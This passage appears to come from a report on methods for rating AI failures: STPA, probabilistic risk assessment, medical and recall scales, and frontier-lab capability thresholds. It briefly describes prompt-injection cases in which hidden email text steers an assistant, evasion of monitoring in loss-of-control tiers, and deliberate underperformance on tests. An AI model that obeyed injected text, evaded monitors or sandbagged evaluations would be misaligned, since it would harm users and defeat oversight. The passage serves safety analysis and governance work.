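In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers how it could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists commands that are missing, incorrect, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. For the command "send a file", the results might be:

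| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The assistant sends a file when it shouldn't | It sends a contract to an address that appears only in a stranger's email |
| It doesn't send a file when it should | A filter blocks a contract that a client needs today |
| It sends a file at the wrong time | The file goes out before the user answers a request for approval |
| It carries on too long | It keeps forwarding files to a contractor whose job has ended |

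Finally, the analyst looks for causes. The model may not distinguish the user's instructions from text in an email. The approval box may show the file's name but not the recipient's address. The user may have seen so many boxes that they approve them without reading, a problem that Doshi and colleagues also raise. The administrator may have left every folder open to the assistant. Only the first cause is in the model, and the company could fix the others without retraining it.

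### Why STPA gives no score

STPA produces a list of constraints for engineers to enforce. *RL-STPA* (2026) calls it a worst-case method because engineers need to address any command that could lead to a loss, however unlikely. This avoids a common problem with new technology, where a low probability estimate may mean only that nobody has seen the failure yet.

STPA can produce very long lists. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 commands could have 80 unsafe commands and 320 loss scenarios. A team can't deal with 320 scenarios at once, and STPA doesn't rank them. One solution is to give each loss a severity category from MIL-STD-882E and start with the scenarios that lead to the worst losses.

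Results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that different people working from the same sources would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. The method records their choices so that others can challenge them.

### An early hazard analysis: Codex

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, describe how OpenAI assessed Codex, an early model for writing code. They first tested what Codex could do, because a hazard analysis normally assumes that engineers know a system's abilities and limits. They then adapted the military severity categories to include harms such as discrimination and radicalisation, and combined severity with five probability levels. A rating of 1A is the most severe and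 most frequent. They published three sample hazards:

| Hazard | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Codex helps a hostile group build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E: acceptable with management review | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that discriminates between groups of people | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |
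| Codex adds security flaws when a programmer's code already has bugs | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | 2C: undesirable, senior managers decide |

The weapons hazard was rated improbable (E) because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. Coding models have since passed those limits, so the rating is out of date. The controls, which included limits on use, lowered the hazard's severity rating from Catastrophic to Major. That reduction is hard to justify, since a weapon built with less help from Codex could kill just as many people.

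The top category in the new severity scale, Catastrophic, is also too broad. It covers death but also "direct harm", which Khlaaf and colleagues define to include emotional injury. On a literal reading, an abusive message that upsets someone belongs in the same category as a fatal accident.

In 2023, Khlaaf criticised this earlier framework because it didn't explain how to assess a model with many applications and its sources of hazards were too general to guide a search. Khlaaf proposed first defining the operating envelope: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system, the groups who might suffer discrimination, and the assets at stake. An analyst then considers how these interact. In one sample entry, a skin-cancer classifier may miss cancer in patients with darker skin because its training data doesn't properly represent some groups, which is a far more specific hazard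 than "bias". Khlaaf rated this hazard 2B, but left the problem of estimating likelihood to future research.

Khlaaf also argued against relying on FMEA for AI, because it focuses on defects in individual components and can miss failures that arise from the system as a whole. FMEA could still serve as one part of a larger assessment. The audit-agent test partly supports this view, because the defects that dominated its results were in the connections between stages.

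### STPA on language models and agents

Doshi and colleagues used steps adapted from STPA to turn the calendar agent's hazards into rules. One rule is that an email must not include details its recipient is not allowed to see. Another is that every change to an event must be followed by an email to each attendee. A program outside the agent would check each action against the rules and allow it, block it or ask the user.

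Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a mathematical model of the agent and its tools. Software searched every sequence of actions up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This is stronger evidence than a low failure rate in tests, but it depends on correct labels. If the calendar marks the medical appointment as public, the rules let the agent mention it. They had not yet built the system to enforce the rules on a real agent.

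Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an AI coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. They found that a command to stop the agent could come too late because monitoring or approval takes time. Safeguards designed for one model could also be too weak for its successor. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may check the explanation instead of the code. All these failures could occur even when every component works as designed.

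The study doesn't rank the hazards, because ranking them without a company's internal data would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". Without that data, it also doesn't show that any of the failures happen in practice. Some of the scenarios came from language models, and this may have affected which ones the analysis covered.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to a tool that uses language models to analyse hazards. Several of the problems were in the software around the model, such as a missing record of a model's response or a report sent out with unresolved errors. Problems can also come from the people using a system. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, an STPA of doctors working with diagnostic AI, includes over-reliance on the system among the risks to examine. In the hospital case, the pharmacists would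 catch fewer errors if the chatbot's usual accuracy made them less careful.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers can quantify risk with probabilistic risk assessment. They break an accident into a sequence of events, estimate the probability of each event and combine the probabilities. In nuclear power, they calculate the chance of each sequence that could damage a reactor's core. The earlier estimate that the chatbot company harms 365 patients a year is a simple example of this method.

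Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the usual calculations don't transfer directly to AI. Engineers can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators and transformers, but they can't divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. The model may also fail in ways that nobody put in the diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

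Multiplying broad probability bands can produce a very wide range. Suppose a company estimates that it has a 1% to 10% chance of facing an email attack this year, that the assistant has a 10% to 100% chance of obeying, and that the other safeguards have a 10% to 100% chance of failing. The chance of a theft is then between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. That range is too wide for setting a budget, but the breakdown shows which estimate to improve first. The company could test the assistant's response to hidden instructions this week, whereas it can't easily measure how many attackers will try.

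Carlucci and colleagues don't think the method can yet work for loss of control over AI. There is no accepted way to divide such an event into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of whether models tend to behave dangerously are still immature. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that structured estimates are still useful when data is scarce, because people have to make decisions anyway and the estimates at least let them examine each other's assumptions. Both positions are reasonable, but an estimate for loss of control would be mostly expert opinion, so a report that includes one should present it separately from measured error rates.

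### Models with no fixed use

Khlaaf would have developers assess a general-purpose model separately for each intended use. A developer could object that all these methods assume a product with a known purpose, which such a model doesn't have. Khlaaf replies that safety engineers don't certify vehicles in general either, and that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. Doshi and colleagues similarly recommend agents built for narrow tasks, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything.

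This works well for the hospital, which decides what its staff use the chatbot for, but less well for a public chatbot. The developer can declare dosing questions outside the intended use, but people will still ask a million of them a day. The declaration protects patients only if the developer enforces it, for example by making the chatbot either refuse to give doses or look them up in a checked reference. An analysis should therefore include uses the developer can predict as well as those it intends.

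Some methods don't require a list of the model's uses. Wisakanto and colleagues start from a model's capabilities, knowledge and possible actions, and trace how these could lead to harm. Carlucci and colleagues analyse the company that builds the model, where weak safeguards are a hazard whatever customers do with it. Both approaches can find dangers before release, but rating the severity of a particular error also requires knowing how someone will use the output.

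## Rating AI failures like outbreaks, drug errors and recalls

Public health agencies often rate a danger without knowing how each person was exposed to it. They count the people who fell ill, assess how badly, and compare the count with the usual number. This approach could suit a public chatbot, because its developer can't list every use in advance but might be able to learn how many people it harms.

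In the dosing case, on the earlier assumptions, each question has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, but the chatbot still injures about one patient a day. The patients go to different hospitals, perhaps days later, and each case looks like an ordinary accidental overdose. Nobody sees the pattern, because the company has the conversations but doesn't know who was injured, and the hospitals treating the patients don't have the conversations.

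Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this split "detection asymmetry". As a real example of low rates and high exposure, they cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That figure doesn't show how many of them the chatbot harmed, because any population that large includes people in crisis. An epidemiologist would want to know the rate among similar people who don't use chatbots.

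Public health has separate ratings for outbreaks, for harm to individual patients and for dangerous products.

### Outbreaks: when a country must raise the alarm

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries report threats to health. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) amended them in 2024. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, according to *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (Burci, 2026). South Centre (2025) notes that the United States rejected the amendments.

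Under Annex 2, a government must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events that might threaten several countries, officials answer four questions. The Regulations weren't written for chatbots, so the last column applies them only by analogy.

| Question | What can justify a yes | Dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Many cases for the place and time, the potential for a high impact, or a need for outside help | Probably, with about 365 people harmed a year |
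| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | An unknown cause, an unusual source, or worse illness than expected | Yes, because a chatbot is an unusual source of overdoses |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Linked events abroad, or something that could carry the danger across a border | Yes, if people in other countries use the chatbot |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Past restrictions, a suspect export, or questions from foreign officials or media | Possibly, if other countries might block the chatbot |

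If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, according to the text of Article 6 reproduced by the Council of the EU. WHO's Director-General decides separately whether the event is an international emergency and, since the amendments, whether it is also a "pandemic emergency".

Officials only count yes answers, so they don't have to decide how many deaths are equivalent to spread across a border. They can also act early, since an event can count as serious before anyone has fallen ill. The failure of a drug or vaccine is also a sign of seriousness, so the lack of a remedy can affect the result.

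For AI, though, the two-of-four rule is probably too easy to meet. Almost any illness linked to a new chatbot with users in several countries would count as both unusual and able to cross borders, even if the chatbot's advice only gave a few people headaches. An AI version could avoid this by requiring that one of the two yeses be for serious impact.

### Pandemics: why fatality alone was a poor guide

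When a new influenza virus spreads, officials must decide how strongly to respond. In 2007, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) introduced an index that ranked pandemics by case fatality, the share of sick people who die. Patient Care Online's *CDC Rates Flu Pandemics on Killing Power, with Category Five the Worst* compared the index's categories to those for hurricanes.

The index soon failed in practice. *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) describes the response to H1N1 influenza in 2009. By 1 May, the CDC knew of 141 confirmed US cases, one death and worrying reports from Mexico, and it advised affected communities to consider closing schools. By 5 May, it knew of 403 cases, most of them mild, and said schools could stay open. Some health departments struggled to explain the change.

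Early fatality figures were too high because doctors noticed the sickest patients first. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013) put the crude fatality rate in the first weeks at 0.3%, about ten times the later estimate. Deaths can also come weeks after infection, which delays the figure. A single rate also hides differences between groups and leaves out effects such as crowded clinics and absent workers.

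Reed and colleagues at the CDC developed the replacement, now called the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework. It plots how easily a virus spreads (transmissibility) against how sick it makes people (clinical severity). Early in a pandemic, officials use several indicators to rate each as "low-moderate" or "moderate-high", which gives four quadrants. Early fatality estimates are biased towards severe cases, so officials treat one as high only if it is above 1%. When they have better data, they score transmissibility from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 7.

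The two scores relate to deaths through a simple product:

Expected deaths = population × share who fall ill × share of the sick who die

For 2009, Reed and colleagues used a US population of 309 million, an illness rate of 20% and a fatality rate of 0.02%, which gives about 12,400 deaths, close to the CDC's later estimate of 12,000. But the framework keeps the two scores separate because pandemics with similar death tolls can need different responses. Schools and employers have to prepare for mass absence if a virus is mild but spreads easily, while early treatment matters more if it spreads slowly but is often severe.

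Separate scores for transmissibility and severity also show which groups are in danger. The 2009 pandemic scored 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity overall. Among people under 18, the scores were 5 and 1, because many caught it and very few died. Among older people, they were 2 and 4. Verbal labels blur these differences. CDC's *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)* calls the 2009 pandemic moderate in both transmissibility and severity, although CDC's *HHS Pandemic Planning Scenarios* labels a severity score of 1 as low and 4 as moderate.

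The dosing case scores very low on scales designed for influenza. Its closest equivalent to an illness rate is the 0.01% of questions that get a dangerous answer, and any rate below 10% scores 1. Splitting the results by group would be more useful, because it could reveal a drug that the chatbot always gets wrong.

The correction for early bias is harder to apply to AI. The first reports of AI harm may also overrepresent dramatic cases, but doctors may miss many others because they never ask whether a patient consulted a chatbot, so a rater wouldn't know whether to adjust the early figures down or up.

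### Patients: nine grades of medication error

NCC MERP (2022), a US council that works to prevent medication errors, has an index that sorts errors into nine categories by what happened to the patient. The categories fit the dosing case well. The examples are invented.

| Category | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | Testers find that the chatbot sometimes gives dangerous doses |
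| B | An error that doesn't reach the patient | A pharmacist catches the wrong dose |
| C | It reaches the patient but does no harm | The patient takes the dose and feels fine |
| D | The patient needs monitoring to confirm there is no harm, or treatment to prevent it | A clinic watches the patient overnight |
| E | Temporary harm that needs treatment | The patient needs medicine for severe vomiting |
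| F | Temporary harm that needs a hospital stay | The patient spends three days on a ward |
| G | Permanent harm | The patient's kidneys never fully recover |
| H | The patient needs treatment to stay alive | Doctors restart the patient's heart |
| I | The error may have contributed to a death | The patient dies |

The index doesn't account for likelihood. The same dangerous answer could fall in any category from B to I, depending on the patient's health and whether anyone checks the dose, so the index is better suited to rating outcomes than to rating chatbots. A company could still use it to tally dangerous answers by category. Of the 36,500 a year, about 365 would fall in categories E to I and the rest in B to D.

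Some category boundaries are unclear for a chatbot. If a user reads a dangerous answer and ignores it, the advice has reached the patient but the drug hasn't, so the error could be B or C. The letters are also an imperfect ranking. A patient whose heart stops but who recovers completely is rated H, which is higher than the G given to a patient with permanent kidney damage. NCC MERP groups E to H together as "Error, Harm", which avoids ranking those two outcomes.

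### Grading medical advice before anyone is hurt

Researchers can't wait for patients to be injured, so they ask doctors to judge what would happen if someone followed a model's advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did this in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) for 100 cases adapted from real requests that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. They also made 1,000 variants by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice.

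For each case, they listed tests, drugs and other steps that a doctor might take, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each step on a scale from 1, for a step that could do severe harm, to 9, for a step that could do severe harm if left out. Scores near the middle meant mild harm or no clear answer. A step counted as severe only if all three agreed, and otherwise it dropped to a lower tier. Language models then compared each AI system's answers with the ratings.

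One case concerned a woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted dangerously to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to keep taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower infusion, which Wu and colleagues present as the weaker answer.

The 2026 update of the study tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test.

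Omissions are easy to miss with the other methods. For example, the dosing case counts only answers that contain a dangerous dose, so it leaves out answers that give the right dose but don't warn a patient with kidney disease to see a doctor first. NCC MERP covers such failures because it treats an error of omission as one that reaches the patient.

The percentages are not rates of injury, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist. The grading was also strict, and a step often counted as missing when an answer only implied it. But the unanimity rule probably kept some dangerous errors out of the severe tier. Comparing chatbots with doing nothing also makes them look better, since a patient without one may well see a doctor.

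The overall score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose those weights because small changes to them had little effect on the ranking of the models. That doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The share of cases with a severe error is easier to interpret than the overall score.

They also ran a randomised trial in which 101 physicians each worked on six cases. Physicians wrote better plans when they could use AI than when they had only conventional resources. However, they often left out the AI's good suggestions and still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. Human review can therefore remove good advice as well as bad, which matters for any rating that gives credit for it.

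Physicians' time limits this kind of grading, and *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a panel of language models as raters instead.

### Products: the three recall classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns each recall to one of three classes, which the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines as follows:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death.
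- **Class II:** the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- **Class III:** the product is not likely to cause harm.

Unlike the medication index, these classes combine severity with likelihood. FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* shows that the FDA must assess both, along with immediate and long-term consequences, before it assigns a class.

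The FDA may not regulate general chatbots, but its definitions still show how hard the dosing case is to classify. The chance of harm from a single question is one in a million, which suggests Class II or even Class III, but over a year the chatbot is almost certain to injure hundreds of people, which suggests Class I. Like FMEA, the definitions leave this choice open, because they refer to "the use of, or exposure to" a product without specifying one use or all uses.

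Under the FDA's definition, a recall can be a removal from the market or a "correction", such as a repair or a new label, so an update to a chatbot would count. The agency decides separately from the recall's class how far the recall must reach, whether the public needs a warning and how to check that the recall worked. AI developers could likewise use a class to show how dangerous a fault is and a separate plan to cover which customers to contact and how to test the fix.

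### An escalation test built from these precedents

Gomez and colleagues combined ideas from public health, finance, aviation and other fields into eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The possible results are to escalate the incident, to send an alert or to discard it. They tried the criteria on ten incidents, of which five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action.

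| Criterion | What the assessor asks | What happened in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Assessors couldn't answer this for single conversations |
| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this field? | Ruled out a case of military targeting |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a model, or did its developer lose control? | Gomez and colleagues report immediate escalation for a cyber-espionage campaign |
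| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with others? | Allowed assessors to rate many small harms together |
| 5. Severity | Does a recognised harm reach Level 4 or 5 out of 5? | Psychological harm and deepfakes fitted the scale badly |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? | Ongoing worldwide harms always met this criterion |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Contributed to the escalation of influence campaigns |
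| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that others share? | Led to an alert about an exposed database |

Criterion 3 follows WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report. It doesn't require proof of harm, because a developer may see its model help with a weapon but never learn what the user did next. The espionage campaign, however, doesn't clearly meet any of the three conditions. Like WHO, Gomez and colleagues ignore intent, so a deliberate attack and an accident go through the same steps.

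The severity criterion caused the most trouble. In one incident, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Another incident involved psychological harm linked to chatbots. Each reached Level 3 in several categories of harm but Level 4 in none, and the scale had no way to combine categories. It also had no descriptions that matched distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity.

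Both incidents still led to escalation, which Gomez and colleagues attribute to rating the small harms together under criterion 4. But if no category reached Level 4, it is unclear how the combined incident passed a test that requires Level 4. The assessors seem to have relied on their own judgement that the harm was severe. That judgement was reasonable, but another team could have applied the same scale and discarded both incidents.

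Gomez and colleagues find similar gaps in existing laws. Many rules apply only after someone has confirmed harm, or treat each event separately. They cite California's SB 53, which refers to "a single incident" and includes a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Under such a threshold, the dosing chatbot could injure 365 people a year without triggering a report, because it injures them one at a time. Under Criterion 4, those injuries would count as one incident because they share a cause.

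Some legal tests, such as whether an incident infringes obligations that protect fundamental rights, are also too vague to apply quickly. Continuous harms are another problem because they have no start date. If a worldwide harm always meets the criterion for spread, officials must either escalate it permanently or ignore it.

For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend a method that banks use for fraud. A bank expects some losses and raises the alarm when they exceed a set tolerance. Health agencies similarly look for illness above the level expected for the time and place. But a chatbot that injures one person a day from its launch never shows a rise, so someone also has to set an absolute limit. Gomez and colleagues warn that without shared definitions, developers will in effect set their own baselines.

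The trial is only a first check. Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they note that other assessors might decide differently. Without an independent list of incidents that deserved escalation, nobody can calculate how many the criteria would miss.

### What spreads, and who adapts

Everyone affected gets the dosing error directly from the chatbot, not from each other, so it is closer to a contaminated water supply than to influenza. The number of people affected depends on how many use the chatbot, and turning it off ends the exposure at once.

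Other AI failures do spread. Suppose the hidden text in the email case also tells the assistant to forward the message to ten people who use the same assistant. If one assistant in five follows that instruction, each compromised assistant compromises two more on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, and Reed and colleagues give any value of 1.8 or more their top score. If a filter cut the share of assistants that comply to one in twenty, the number would fall to 0.5 and the outbreak would die out. But email travels in seconds, so the 12 days the CDC needed to refine its assessment in 2009 would be far too long.

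Errors can also pass between people and models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a 2026 study, examined whether models repeat a doctor's mistaken suggestions. Clinicians graded 246 harmful suggestions on WHO's scale, from mild harm to death, so the researchers could see which levels of harm the models passed on. Gomez and colleagues describe a larger case, in which a Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda for AI systems to absorb. In one audit, ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time.

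The biggest difference from most outbreaks is that AI failures can involve an adversary who adapts. Viruses also evolve to resist drugs, but their mutations are random. An attacker can test different wordings against a filter until one works, then save it for the most valuable target. Attackers who know a reporting threshold can keep each operation below it or divide the work among several companies' models. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state-run influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

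More data about an outbreak usually improves the forecast, as it did in 2009. The same is true of the dosing chatbot, because last month's error rate is a fair guide to next month's if the model and its users stay much the same. But a month without thefts involving the email assistant may only mean that nobody has tried yet.

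## Thresholds and scales for catastrophe

Catastrophe planners argue that the worst outcomes need their own scales because people can't learn from them by trial and error. A company whose chatbot harms one patient a day can change the chatbot and see whether the injuries stop. A disaster that kills millions of people doesn't allow this, and human extinction would leave no survivors to learn from it.

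Averages also hide such outcomes. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The average is 100 deaths a year, which makes the system look roughly as dangerous as the dosing chatbot. But it would most likely run for decades without hurting anyone, so its safety record would not reveal the danger. An analyst could still rank the two dangers by average deaths, but the ranking would depend on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which nobody could check against experience.

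Ordinary severity scales also lack separate levels for the largest disasters. The top category of MIL-STD-882E starts at one death or a loss of $10 million, so a fatal accident with an infusion pump gets the same rating as a pandemic that kills a billion people.

### Nuclear events: INES

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. According to IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, each level is about ten times as severe as the one below, which would make a Level 7 accident about 1,000 times as severe as a Level 4. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns against reading the levels as fixed multiples,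 because only some of the criteria are numerical. Level 7 has no upper limit, so it includes both Chernobyl and Fukushima, although Fukushima released far less radioactive material.

Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and damage to "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards meant to prevent an accident. An event that hurts nobody can therefore still get a rating, and it can reach Level 3 if no safeguards were left.

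The IAEA tells countries not to use INES to trigger an emergency response or to compare the safety of different plants. Emergency teams follow separate rules, so they don't have to wait for a rating, and officials can take the time to get the rating right. Security teams, by contrast, often use CVSS scores to decide how fast to respond to a vulnerability.

### Asteroids: the Torino scale

Astronomers rate possible collisions with Earth on the Torino scale, which the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999. They assign a level from 0 to 10 based on the probability of a collision and the object's energy, which they use as a proxy for damage. Levels 3 and 4 both require at least a 1% chance of a collision, but Level 3 is for local destruction and Level 4 is for regional devastation. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen.

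Combining probability and damage in one number makes the ranking odd near the top of the scale. A certain collision that would destroy a small area is Level 8, while a serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe is only Level 6 or 7. Cox found the same kind of reversal in risk matrices.

The scale also describes who should pay attention and when. NASA advises that Levels 3 and 4 merit attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than a decade away. At Level 6, governments may need contingency plans if the encounter is less than three decades away. The level doesn't account for the time remaining, so one encounter may require planning now while another at the same level requires none yet.

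After its discovery in 2004, the asteroid Apophis reached Level 4, the highest rating so far, according to Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*. Later observations lowered the rating, as they usually do. But early warnings about very unlikely impacts frightened people, which the scale's creator, Richard Binzel, called "the opposite of what was intended". Donald Yeomans of NASA complained that the public saw the agency predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next. Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* reports that astronomers then reworded the scale to make clear that further observations usually reduce the risk to zero.

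An asteroid's orbit is predictable, so further observations settle whether it will hit Earth. More tests of an AI model may not settle whether it will cause a catastrophe, because its developer can retrain it and its users can connect it to new tools.

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger extended the Torino scale to other global threats in 2018. Their six-colour scale is based mainly on a threat's probability over the next century, adjusted for severity. They rated AI red and asteroids green. Such a scale can help a government compare threats, but it depends on expert guesses about probability and can't rate a particular model or incident.

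### Capability thresholds at three developers

The leading AI developers set thresholds for what a model can do. If a model reaches one, the developer is supposed to add safeguards or stop before anyone is hurt. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such policies, in an edition that predates the versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies described here.

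OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger passes five tests, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* summarises:

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a believable path from the capability to severe harm |
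| Measurable | Evaluations can track the capability |
| Severe | The harm would meet OpenAI's definition |
| Novel | People couldn't already do this without frontier AI |
| Immediate or irreversible | The harm would come at once, or nobody could undo it |

The dosing error fails the test for severity because it harms hundreds of people a year, not thousands, and the email theft fails it too. The test for measurability is harder to defend, because a danger doesn't become smaller when nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts some areas that fail a test into a separate group for research, which in 2025 included undermining safeguards and working autonomously for long periods.

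The tracked areas are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and the thresholds are called High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI applied this threshold to Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a few days of evaluations, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning whenever it was used as an agent. OpenAI took these steps without proof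 that Astra had crossed the threshold, which was sensible because waiting for proof could have meant finding out from an attack.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives no number of deaths. It describes catastrophic risks as those of the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It has four thresholds:

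| Threshold | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to make a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
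| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double pace multiplies it by 81. The threshold for misaligned AI depends on use as well as ability, because it applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that can access sensitive assets.

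Anthropic originally attached a fixed set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, to each threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped specifying fixed safeguards for future models because it had found this approach too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. It also no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, arguing that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delays in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

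An argument can account for new evidence better than an old list, but outsiders can check a list more easily. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can involve a lot of judgement. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic has since revised the threshold's definition twice.

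Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. In April, the company added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less extreme risks, including one for a model's stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes these lower levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

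All these thresholds depend on tests, and a model that deliberately did badly on them would look safer than it is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Risk tiers under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, asks developers to define their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must require capabilities the model does not yet have.

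OpenAI wrote a second framework partly to meet the Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far below the severe harm in its Preparedness Framework. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, which it defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory:

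| Tier | Skill | Ability to escape oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but below the level of human experts | Deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

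Each tier combines two abilities that may not develop together. A model that excels at science but can't deceive would be Tier 3 for science and Tier 1 for deception, and OpenAI doesn't explain how to rate it.

The tiers avoid one problem with jailbreak ratings by using fixed baselines, so a dangerous ability still counts after every competitor has it. To decide whether a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Google DeepMind, however, considers competitors when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. The same comparison could let three labs excuse one another's jailbreaks, but here it applies to much larger harms.

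### Degrees of lost control

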